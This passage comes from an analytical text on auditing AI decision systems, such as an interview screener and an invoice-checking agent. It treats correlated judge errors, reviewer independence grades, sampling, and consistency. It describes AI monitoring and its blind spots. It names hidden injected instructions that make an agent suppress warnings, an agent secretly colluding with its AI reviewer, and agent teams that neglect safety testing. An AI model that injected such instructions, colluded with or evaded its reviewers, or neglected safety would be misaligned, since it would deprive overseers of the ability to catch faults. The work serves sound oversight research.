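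The value 0.44 comes from a real test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. For each pair, 100 people had already answered, and Kohli counted the most common answer as correct. To express how much a panel's votes overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey research. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

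*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent reviewers. The average correlation in this test was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. In another test, where the models chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were worth 1.99. Adding more models barely helps. At a correlation of 0.44, even a thousand would be worth less than 2.3.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar collections of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best model requires a set of correct answers.

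Pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456.

To check whether ambiguous sentences explained the models' shared errors, Kohli looked at only the pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed. The nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. By a rougher estimate, ten human answers per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent answers, so people's errors overlap too, but less. The test used models from 2025 or earlier on short language puzzles, and the correlation could be quite different for newer models reading interview transcripts. An auditor can measure it on a few hundred records with known answers, and should do so before treating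 a unanimous panel as strong evidence.

The formula for the number of independent reviewers describes how much an average of many votes varies, but it doesn't determine how many faults every reviewer will miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that if each model misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, up to 4.6% of all faults might go undetected no matter how many such models are used. The true figure could be much lower, because the same correlation can arise in other ways.

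### Substrate independence

Some faults are hard for any reviewer to catch, so reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same ones. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than chance would predict.

Shared components add to the problem. Substrate independence is the degree to which a reviewer and the system it reviews avoid sharing models, tools, safeguards and hosting that could fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it from 0 to 3:

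| Grade | What the two systems share | Example for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The vendor's own model rechecks its scores |
| 1 | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | A newer model from the same vendor, on the vendor's servers |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | Another company's model with the auditor's own tools |
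| 3 | No component that learned from data, and no route by which the records arrive | Several companies' models plus fixed rules, working from recordings that the auditor obtained separately |

If a company won't disclose its components, the grade can't exceed 1. That could easily happen with the screener, since the employer may not know which model its vendor uses.

A fixed rule-checking program does not use the audited system's model, but it can still read the same incomplete records. If it receives only the 30-minute transcripts, it will not detect anything missing after minute 30. The person who wrote its rules may also have made the same mistake as the person who set up the system.

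A recent experiment gives direct evidence that a model can inherit a blind spot. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises work by Fornasiere and colleagues on "activation oracles", models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. The researchers built them from models with a planted obsession, either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle caught the other obsession but was worse at detecting its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that had each learned a secret word. Oracles examine internal activity rather than decision records, so the result may not transfer exactly, but it shows that a reviewer can miss a problem because of the model it was built from, not just because the case is difficult.

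In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, an outside firm that uses the reviewed agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of one kind of fault that the agent missed. With grade 3 components and better-protected records, the figure rises to 77.3%. Both results depend on the researchers' assumptions, including that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have a shared cause, a percentage nobody has measured for real audits.

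A model may also favour text that it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement of 0.520 for GPT-4, where zero would mean no favouritism. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models. Self-preference is also hard to measure because a model's own answer is sometimes the better one. The risk is greatest where a reviewer assesses written reasons. If one model writes "reduced for kidney function" and the same model later reviews the dose, it may find the explanation convincing simply because it would have written the same thing. The problem is less obvious with the interview screener, where applicants who practised their answers with a chatbot might impress both the screener and a reviewer built on the same model.

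A system under review may also influence its reviewer through the text it leaves in the records, so the reviewer should treat that text as evidence and never as instructions.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Automated reviewers are weakest where even experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and were given by researchers confident in their judgement.

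The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

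General ability doesn't seem to make a model good at this task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both ranked among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some questions about decision records, like the ones in *TASTE*, may not have a definite answer. An example is whether it was reasonable for a pharmacist to approve a dose for a frail patient who was about to go home, as opposed to whether the pharmacist checked the patient's weight. In the *TASTE* experiment, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions, and 68% of the time for confident judgements made afterwards. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. An auditor who wants to test a model on hard cases should therefore have her human experts discuss them before she treats their labels as correct.

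### Who signs the opinion

Financial auditors already use language models, and their regulators have had to decide who is responsible for the results. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which it described as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance covers the risks that the AI tool produces poor output, that staff misuse good output, and that the method doesn't comply with auditing standards. Firms can reduce these risks through tool design, certification, staff training and human review, and the FRC leaves the balance among these measures to professional judgement.

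Under the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*, the audit firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, keep full responsibility for the audit's quality. That responsibility does not move to the software or its supplier. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, published by ACCA, a professional body for accountants, confirms that the human auditor is always accountable. Its examples of AI use include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts to test a company's reported revenue.

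Ghanem and Al-Bander say that American audit regulators also expect a human to remain responsible when auditors use generative AI. Their own protocol lets AI systems gather evidence and suggest explanations, but requires a named person to issue the opinion, with the authority to withhold it. The British guidance applies to financial audits, so it doesn't bind someone who audits an interview screener. The principle would be easy to apply there too, though, and rejected applicants would at least know whom to hold to account.

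Making that responsibility meaningful is harder. The screener's auditor can read all 585 flagged interviews, but she also signs off on the 9,415 that the model passed, ten of which are faulty. If she reads 300 of the passed interviews at random, she has a 72% chance of finding none of the ten, and she may wrongly conclude that the model misses nothing.

She could learn more by planting faults. If she alters 100 fault-free records, mixes them in with the rest and the model flags 90 of them, she can estimate its detection rate for those kinds of fault with a standard error of about three percentage points. She can estimate the false-flag rate by checking which of the model's flags on the real records are wrong. But she can plant only the faults she thinks of. If she had never heard about the transcription vendor's billing, she would probably not have planted an interview that stopped at 30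 minutes.

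## The three kinds of review compared and combined

An automated reviewer can't learn about a system by talking to its engineers, as an internal auditor can. The three kinds of review also differ in other ways:

| | Internal review | Third-party auditor | Automated external reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially all records, and the people who built the system | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Whatever records it receives |
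| Speed | Days, if managers want an answer | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours |
| Cost | Moderate | High, with few qualified auditors | Low per record, plus people's time to check flags |
| Coverage | Samples and known problems | Samples, usually at intervals | Every record, but mainly for the faults in its instructions |
| Incentive to report | Weak if a finding hurts colleagues | Stronger, but weaker if the company chooses and pays | Depends on who controls it and receives the results |
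| Shared blind spots | Assumptions shared with colleagues | Reliance on the company's records and explanations | Faults that the audited model also misses |
| Who answers for the opinion | Head of internal audit, to the board | The firm and the person who signs | The person who relies on its results |

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), published by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes internal evaluations as more mature than independent ones but unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently. Some businesses told the NTIA that their internal reviews would be less thorough if they had to publish them, which is a reason to have an outside reviewer write the public assessment.

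### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. Earlier sections gave their scales for evidence independence and substrate independence. The third scale covers principal independence:

| Grade | Who does the review |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent itself, or the people who operate it |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line |
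| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

The scale has no obvious place for an internal audit department that reports to the board, though it would presumably get a 1.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. The argument for this rule is that one weakness is enough to get an undeserved good opinion: a reviewer the audited party controls, a reviewer with the same blind spots as the system, or a record the audited party can rewrite. If a regulator appointed an auditor who ran the audited company's model on the agent's own account of its work, the grades would be 3, 0 and 0, so the audit would get a 0.

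For the interview screener, an employer might hire an outside firm (2) that uses another company's model and its own tools (2) but works from the vendor's ordinary logs (1). The overall grade is 1. Better-protected logs would raise it, but hiring a more independent firm wouldn't.

### The invoice-checking example

To show what the grades could mean in practice, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and reports any mismatch. They consider four faults:

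- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning.
- A duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details.
- An operator edits the log of mismatches afterwards.
- The agent and an AI reviewer secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

They then calculate the chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the agent missed. This is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault multiplied by the chance that the auditors report it, and it is zero if the fault would leave no trace in the records.

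The estimates assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches and a hired outside firm 90%. They also assume that 90% of the faults an agent misses have a cause that would make any reviewer from the same model family miss them too. Such a reviewer catches nearly all of the remaining 10%, or 9.9% of all the faults the agent misses. An internal team using this reviewer therefore catches and reports 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%. For a reviewer that combines several companies' models with fixed rules, the assumed catch rate is 85.9% for the hidden instruction and secret coordination, and 100% for the duplicate invoice. Tamper-evident records always reveal an edited log.

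| Audit | Grades (principal, substrate, evidence) | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret coordination | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
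| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from assumptions, not measurements, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting them as expected detection rates for a real system.

The worst case matters most when someone can choose which fault to commit. For accidents such as the screener's 30-minute limit, an average weighted by how often each fault occurs would be more useful.

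### How far to trust the calculation

The internal team does badly partly because the calculation counts only the chance that people report what the software finds, and leaves out faults the team's auditors would find themselves. If they independently caught 30% of the faults that leave a trace, the 5.9% would rise to about 22%. The zeros would remain, at least if the auditors had only the provider's logs to work from.

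False flags are also left out, so more checking always looks better. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis by Taiko Toeda that shows how a second check can do harm. Suppose a first check passes 900 decisions, nine of which (1%) are faulty. If a second check misses the same nine and wrongly holds back 45 sound decisions, nine of the 855 decisions that pass both checks are faulty, or 1.05%.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If 80% to 95% of misses have a shared cause and the internal team reports 40% to 80% of what it catches, the 5.9% could range from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% depends on a generous assumption about the highest substrate grade. Fixed rules can match invoices but can't detect a hidden instruction, so the highest grade may be no better against hidden instructions and secret coordination than a single model from another company. In that case, the 77.3% falls to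 45.8% and the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6%. The order of the four audits stays the same.

The lowest-grade rule also puts some audits in the wrong order. An audit with a 2 on every scale has a worst case of 45.8%. The internal team with different models and attested records has an overall grade of only 1, but its worst case is better, at 51.6%. A regulator's auditor with the same models but ordinary provider logs also gets a 1, and its worst case is zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared 1,158 pairs of audits with different overall grades. The audit with the higher grade had a better worst case than the other in 70.5% of pairs, an equal one in 24.2% and a worse one in 5.4%.

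Averaging the three grades would be worse than using the lowest one, because it overstated the worst-case result for 92.2% of the possible combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest-grade rule. It makes sense to publish all three grades, as the protocol requires, and to treat the overall grade as a quick warning. Better numbers would have to come from experiments, and the proposal is to plant these faults in test agents and count how many each kind of reviewer finds.

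### A combined arrangement for the interview screener

The employer could use all three kinds of review. The table shows how that might work for October's 10,000 interviews, with the earlier example's 100 faulty decisions, 90% detection rate and 5% false-flag rate:

| Who | Task | Time at two minutes a record |
|---|---|---|
| Software under the audit firm's control | Review all 10,000 records | No staff time |
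| The employer's compliance staff | Examine the 585 flagged records and correct faulty decisions | 20 hours |
| Outside auditor | Reread 100 of the flagged records that staff dismissed | 3 hours |
| Outside auditor | Read 600 records that the software did not flag | 20 hours |

This takes about 43 hours, compared with 333 for reading everything. The audit firm keeps its own copy of the flags, so the employer can't discard one unnoticed.

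The auditor rereads dismissed flags because only 15% of the flags are correct, and staff who reject most of them may start rejecting the rest unread. Caputo worries about reviewers who simply agree with the system they are checking, and suggests randomly auditing their responses and monitoring how fast they work. Someone who clears 585 flags in an hour spends about six seconds on each. If the staff wrongly dismiss 30 of the 90 correct flags, a sample of 100 from the 525 dismissed records would contain about six of those mistakes.

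### Why the auditor must read unflagged records

If the software flags 585 records in each of two months, 90 of them correctly each time, but misses 10 faults in the first month and 110 in the second, its detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. Someone who read every flagged record but no others would not notice the fall, because they would find 90 faults in both months.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the fault rate among records that nobody reviews:

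overall fault rate × (1 − share of faults caught) / (1 − share of records reviewed).

The chance that an unflagged applicant received a faulty decision is 1% × 0.10 / 0.9415 in the first month, which is 0.11%, or about 1 in 940. In the second month it is 2% × 0.55 / 0.9415, which is 1.17%, or about 1 in 86.

The auditor would see the difference in her 600 unflagged records. She would probably find one fault or none in the first month and about seven in the second. Seven faults would imply about 110 in all the unflagged records, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 45 to 225. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the software's detection rate is well below 90%. Finding no faults would be less conclusive, since up to about 47 could remain among the unflagged records.

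*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes a real case of this problem. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the postings it flagged would have been reassuring. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. The long postings were for better-paid jobs, so the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

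An automated reviewer could miss faults in long interviews for the same reason. Farahat recommends dividing the records into groups and sampling most heavily where misses are likely, because a simple random sample contains very few misses. The screener's auditor might read every unflagged interview over 30 minutes and a random selection of the rest. She should mark each interview before she sees the screener's score. A person's labels for the job postings followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although this result was only suggestive.

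The problem is worst when the software flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In the combined arrangement, compliance staff would have had nothing to examine. Statistical corrections can't help either, because a check that flags nothing gives no information about the true fault rate.

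The language model behind the check had detected many of the defects, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for mistakes in the customer's basket or in confirming an order, and it scored 113 of the 114 notes about these under "brand voice". The final pass-or-fail decision depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks, not on the scores. The study covers one company, and its test conversations included an unusually large share of difficult cases, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Reviewing a small sample of unflagged conversations would still have exposed the fault quickly.

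Medical researchers call a related mistake verification bias. If only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, the first test seems to detect more disease than it does, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The usual remedy is to also give the definitive test to a random sample of patients with negative results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* adds that the sample must be large enough to contain a reasonable number of missed cases. Doctors have good reason to hesitate because the definitive test can injure a healthy person, whereas rereading an interview takes only the auditor's time.

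### Whether more layers dilute responsibility

When several groups check the screener, each may assume that another will catch a problem, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in teams of AI agents.

In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

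The researchers had either a single agent do all the work or a manager agent divide it among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A team's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of its results on another.

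Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, and they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

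The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the transcripts and find out why the teams did worse. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often, and when they saw harmful results they were less likely to try to fix them. In the sepsis task, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to four once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

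This is indirect evidence about audits. The agents were building software, all of them were Claude models, and the researchers had deliberately made the two goals incompatible. People may also behave differently when their jobs or professional licences are at stake. But the combined arrangement could fail in the same way, because each person in it also sees only part of the process. Gomez and colleagues similarly warn that when a company mixes internal and outside auditors, unclear roles can lead to "fragmented accountability" and confusion about who must act on a finding.

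The employer could make one person responsible for the screener's decisions, from the recording to the final score, with the authority to question any vendor and stop the system. The outside auditor would lose their independence by taking this job, so it should go to an employee who doesn't report to the head of recruitment. The written requirements could begin with the hiring policy's rule that every score must reflect the whole interview.

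## What it means for decisions to be consistent

The screener could obey the rule that every score must reflect the whole interview, and still reject one applicant while passing another whose interview was just as good. An employer that promises "consistent" decisions might mean any of five things, and an auditor has to test each one separately:

| Kind of consistency | Test on the screener's records | How a screener could pass this test and fail another |
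|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: the same system, given the same input again, reaches the same decision | Score each of 300 recorded interviews ten times | It marks down foreign-sounding names every time (fails invariance) |
| Invariance: the decision does not change when only irrelevant features of the input change | Change the names or correct the spelling in the transcripts, then score them again | It ignores names, but November's version is stricter than October's (fails like-case consistency) |
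| Like-case consistency: cases alike in every relevant respect get the same decision, across people and over time | Find pairs of applicants with equivalent answers and qualifications, and compare their results | It passes everyone who scores 50, although the hiring policy requires 60 (fails the written rule) |
| Fit between reasons and decision: the decision follows from the stated reasons | Show someone the reasons alone and ask them to predict the decision | It rejects one applicant for "no sales experience" and passes an equally inexperienced one as a "strong communicator" (fails like-case consistency) |
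| Fit with a written rule: the decision is one that the rule allows | Apply the hiring policy to the facts in the record | The policy allows either result for scores of 60 to 70, and the same interview passes on one run and fails on the next (fails repeatability) |

To test repeatability or invariance, the auditor needs a working copy of the system as it was when it made the decisions. She can run the other three tests with good records alone, even if the vendor has since replaced the model.

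An auditor can catch some contradictions by reading the record. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a trial in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to check that a chatbot's reply asked the user no follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that the reply asked such questions and therefore failed, but then recorded the criterion as met.

### How often two runs disagree

Suppose the screener passes a borderline applicant with probability *p* each time it scores her interview. Two runs disagree if she passes and then fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if she fails and then passes, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

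2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is 50% when *p* is 0.5, 18% when *p* is 0.9 and about 2% when *p* is 0.99.

In an earlier example, 300 of 10,000 applicants got a different result when the screener scored their interviews a second time. Two situations could produce that number. The screener might give 9,400 applicants the same result every time and decide the other 600 at random with even odds, so about half of the 600 would get a different result. Or, each time it scores an interview, it might have a 1.5% chance of giving the applicant the opposite of their usual result. The two results would then differ for about 3% of applicants, since 2 × 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.03.

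The auditor can find out which by scoring every interview ten times. If 600 applicants are borderline, nearly all of them will have mixed results, often close to an even split. If any applicant can get a freak result, about 1,400 will have mixed results, nearly all of them split nine to one.

The remedies differ too. Taking the majority of three runs would reduce the freak results from about 150 to about seven. It would not help an applicant with a 50% chance, because her chance would still be 50%. Either a recruiter would have to decide her case, or the employer would have to accept a random result.

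### Consistent answers can be wrong

A system can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong every time. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) separated repeatability from correctness by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already done the same.

Yorke compared eight set-ups of the model. These included one without the worked examples, one that called for reasoning as well as a label, and one that specified which historical period the questions came from. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human label, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

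Yorke also ran GPT-4o five times with the same default set-up. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels. All of the disagreement came from 65 questions (5.42%), and the other questions kept the same label in all five runs. On those 65 questions, two runs disagreed about half the time, which is about as often as two coin tosses would.

Changing the set-up had a larger effect. Across the eight set-ups, 24.3% of questions received more than one label. Labels have more chances to differ across eight set-ups than across two runs, so comparing pairs is fairer. Between 5.0% and 11.6% of each alternative's labels differed from the default's. The repeated runs took place about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, which could account for some of that difference.

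Some disagreements were reasonable. In March 2006 an MP asked the prime minister to help women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis and women at risk of homelessness. The human coders and five set-ups chose "Law and Crime", while three chose "Social Welfare". Both labels fit, but the coding scheme allowed only one.

Agreement was also a poor guarantee of correctness. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same label and the human coders chose a different one. The humans may have been wrong about some of these, but the eight set-ups used the same model, so their judgments were not independent and their agreement is weak evidence against the human label.

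Measuring accuracy only on questions where all set-ups agree can also make a system look more accurate than it is. All eight labels were available for 1,199 questions, and the set-ups agreed on 908 of them. The shared label matched the human label on 717 of those 908, or 79.0%, and differed on 191. The default set-up's accuracy on all 1,199 was 69.6%, so it matched the human label on only about 40% of the 291 questions where the set-ups disagreed. Dropping those questions raised its reported accuracy by more than nine percentage points, although its labels stayed the same.

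A vendor could do the same by publishing the screener's accuracy only for interviews on which several runs agreed. The figure would be fair if recruiters decided all the other interviews, because it would then describe the part of the work the screener does, but otherwise it is misleading. An auditor should ask how many cases the vendor left out and what kind they were, since in Yorke's experiment the filter removed half the questions about public lands.

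### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models decide some individual cases differently. Suppose two versions of the screener each get 100 of 10,000 applicants wrong, with no overlap between the two groups. Both versions are 99% accurate, but 200 people's results depend on which one the employer installed.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a way to find such cases and send them to people. They train many copies of a model from different random starting points and keep those whose error rate is within three percentage points of the best copy's. For each case, they average the probabilities from several copies and measure how far the average is from 0.5. They then slightly alter the numbers that represent the input inside the model,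 and subtract the average change in the copies' probabilities from that distance. If the resulting score is below a threshold, a person decides the case.

Here is how that might work for three applicants, with a threshold of 0.25 (all values are invented):

| Applicant | Average probability of passing | Distance from 0.5 | Average change after small alterations | Score | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
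| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Screener |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Recruiter |
| C | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Recruiter |

Applicant C looks safe on the average alone, but tiny changes to her transcript could have given a very different probability.

In one test, models had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. With a single model, about 40% of the wrong answers escaped human review. With three copies this fell to about 25%, and with all 100 copies to about 15%. About ten copies gave most of the benefit. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that some errors will always escape, because the copies can agree on a wrong answer.

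The method can create a lot of work. The researchers let the share of cases sent to people exceed the model's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. If the screener got 1% of decisions wrong, recruiters might have to read up to 1,600 interviews a month, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each. The method also requires training copies of the model and altering its internal numbers, which an employer that rents its screener can't do. That employer could instead compare several set-ups, as Yorke did, and send recruiters the interviews where the results differ.

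A cheaper approach is to ask for human review whenever a single model's confidence is low, but how many answers this flags depends heavily on the set-up. Yorke flagged answers with a confidence score below 0.99 in all eight set-ups, and the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Where the model wrote out its reasoning first, the score may not have applied to its final answer.

### Testing a single decision for bias

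A rejected applicant wants to know whether she would have passed if she had been a man. In a counterfactual test, the auditor changes her sex in the input, leaves everything else alone and has the system score her again. This comes closer to answering her question than the average gap between men and women, which can't show what would have happened in her case.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried this on a simple scoring model that stood in for a hiring system. The model was trained on US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a "pass". For each of 14,653 people, Barach changed sex, race and an over-40 marker to the values of the group treated as advantaged, and kept education, working hours and type of employment the same. The decision changed for 8.0% of people, from a rejection to a pass for 0.90% and from a pass to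 a rejection for the rest.

One rejected person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to pass. Barach's method also itemises the reasons for such a change, and here it attributed 21.5 points to sex, age and race together. About 17 points remain unexplained because the itemised reasons come from a second, simpler model. An applicant given this explanation would learn that the change was large, but not exactly what caused it.

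Barach found that reading the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score would uncover 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers chose people by group membership. An auditor who can rescore everyone doesn't need the ranking, because the test identifies each rejection that turns into a pass and she could read just those 0.90%. The test also defines who counts as "harmed", so these figures are not evidence that it finds the cases a court would call discrimination.

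The test is harder to run on a language model because results can vary without any change to the input. If an applicant has a 50% chance of passing, her result will differ between the original and the altered version half the time, even if her sex has no effect on the model's decision. The auditor might therefore run each version 50 times and compare the pass rates. For this applicant, random variation alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

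Messy text causes a similar problem. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos and informal spelling to passages used to measure bias in language models that act as judges. The models became more likely to take a side where they had previously withheld judgement. The changes were meant to preserve the meaning, but no human readers checked that they did. An auditor would still be wise to test the screener on real transcripts, with their mistakes, as well as on tidy ones.

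### How consistent people are

A 3% disagreement rate looks less bad when compared with how often recruiters disagree with one another. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently, and the auditor measures how far their answers differ. The audit can be quick because nobody needs to know the right answer, but for the same reason it can't reveal an error that everyone makes.

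*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a Harvard Business Review article, describes noise audits at two financial firms. About 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four realistic cases, without knowing the study was about consistency. The researchers expressed the difference between two people's answers as a percentage of their average, so answers of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%.

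Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a later book that they wrote with Kahneman, add a study of criminal sentences. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book, gives the results of an audit at an insurance company. The figures are strikingly high:

| Judgement | Difference between two people judging the same case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations at the first financial firm | 48% on average | Kahneman and colleagues |
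| Valuations at the second financial firm | 60% on average | Kahneman and colleagues |
| Insurance premiums | 55% (median) | strategy+business |
| Insurance claims | 43% (median) | strategy+business |
| Criminal sentences | 3.5 years, where the average sentence was seven years | Sibony and Sunstein |

Experience barely reduced these differences, which averaged 46% and 62% at the two financial firms among employees with at least five years in the job. Individuals are also inconsistent over time. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

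These percentages cannot be compared directly with the screener's 3%, because they measure differences in amounts, while the screener makes pass-or-fail decisions. The employer would have to run its own noise audit, with recruiters and the screener judging the same interviews.

Even a clear result in the screener's favor would need careful interpretation. Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts: some judges are harsher than others overall, each judge varies from day to day, and different judges are harsh about different things. Replacing 20 recruiters with one screener removes the differences between recruiters, but the screener's own quirks then affect every applicant. If it undervalues people who pause before answering, all of them will be marked down, whereas before they might have met a recruiter who didn't mind.

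### Who decides which differences are relevant

Invariance and like-case consistency both depend on a list of relevant features, which no test can supply. Barach sorted the census data into protected features, such as sex, and "merit" features, such as education and weekly working hours. Reversing every decision that the test flagged raised women's pass rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below 80%, the usual American warning level for discrimination in hiring. The gap remains partly because merit features also differ between men and women.

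Whether working hours are a fair criterion is a question about values. An employer might reasonably want someone who can work full time. A critic could reply that past hours mostly show who was looking after children. The auditor can run the test under each assumption to measure how much the answer affects the result, but she has no special authority to decide the question.

The law determines part of the list of relevant features by forbidding the use of some. For the dose adviser, professional guidelines determine much of the list, which includes weight and kidney function but not the patient's surname. For the screener, the employer decides most of the rest. It knows the job, but it also benefits from a list that makes its decisions look consistent. Because no two applicants are exactly alike, an employer that may choose the relevant differences after making its decisions can explain away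 any inconsistency.

The employer should therefore publish its list before the audit, so that applicants and regulators can object to it. The list will inevitably omit something. If an applicant has a relevant qualification that nobody thought of, the employer could add it to the list with a written reason and apply it to all later applicants, much as courts follow their own earlier rulings.

### When the written rule is ambiguous

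Even an agreed rule may not produce consistent decisions. If a hiring policy asks for "good communication", a reader has to decide whether this means speaking fluently or listening well. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls this ambiguity and distinguishes it from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary isn't. A policy that clearly meant fluent speech would still be vague about how fluent a candidate must be. A model that has to give a score must settle both questions, and the record may not show that it made a choice.

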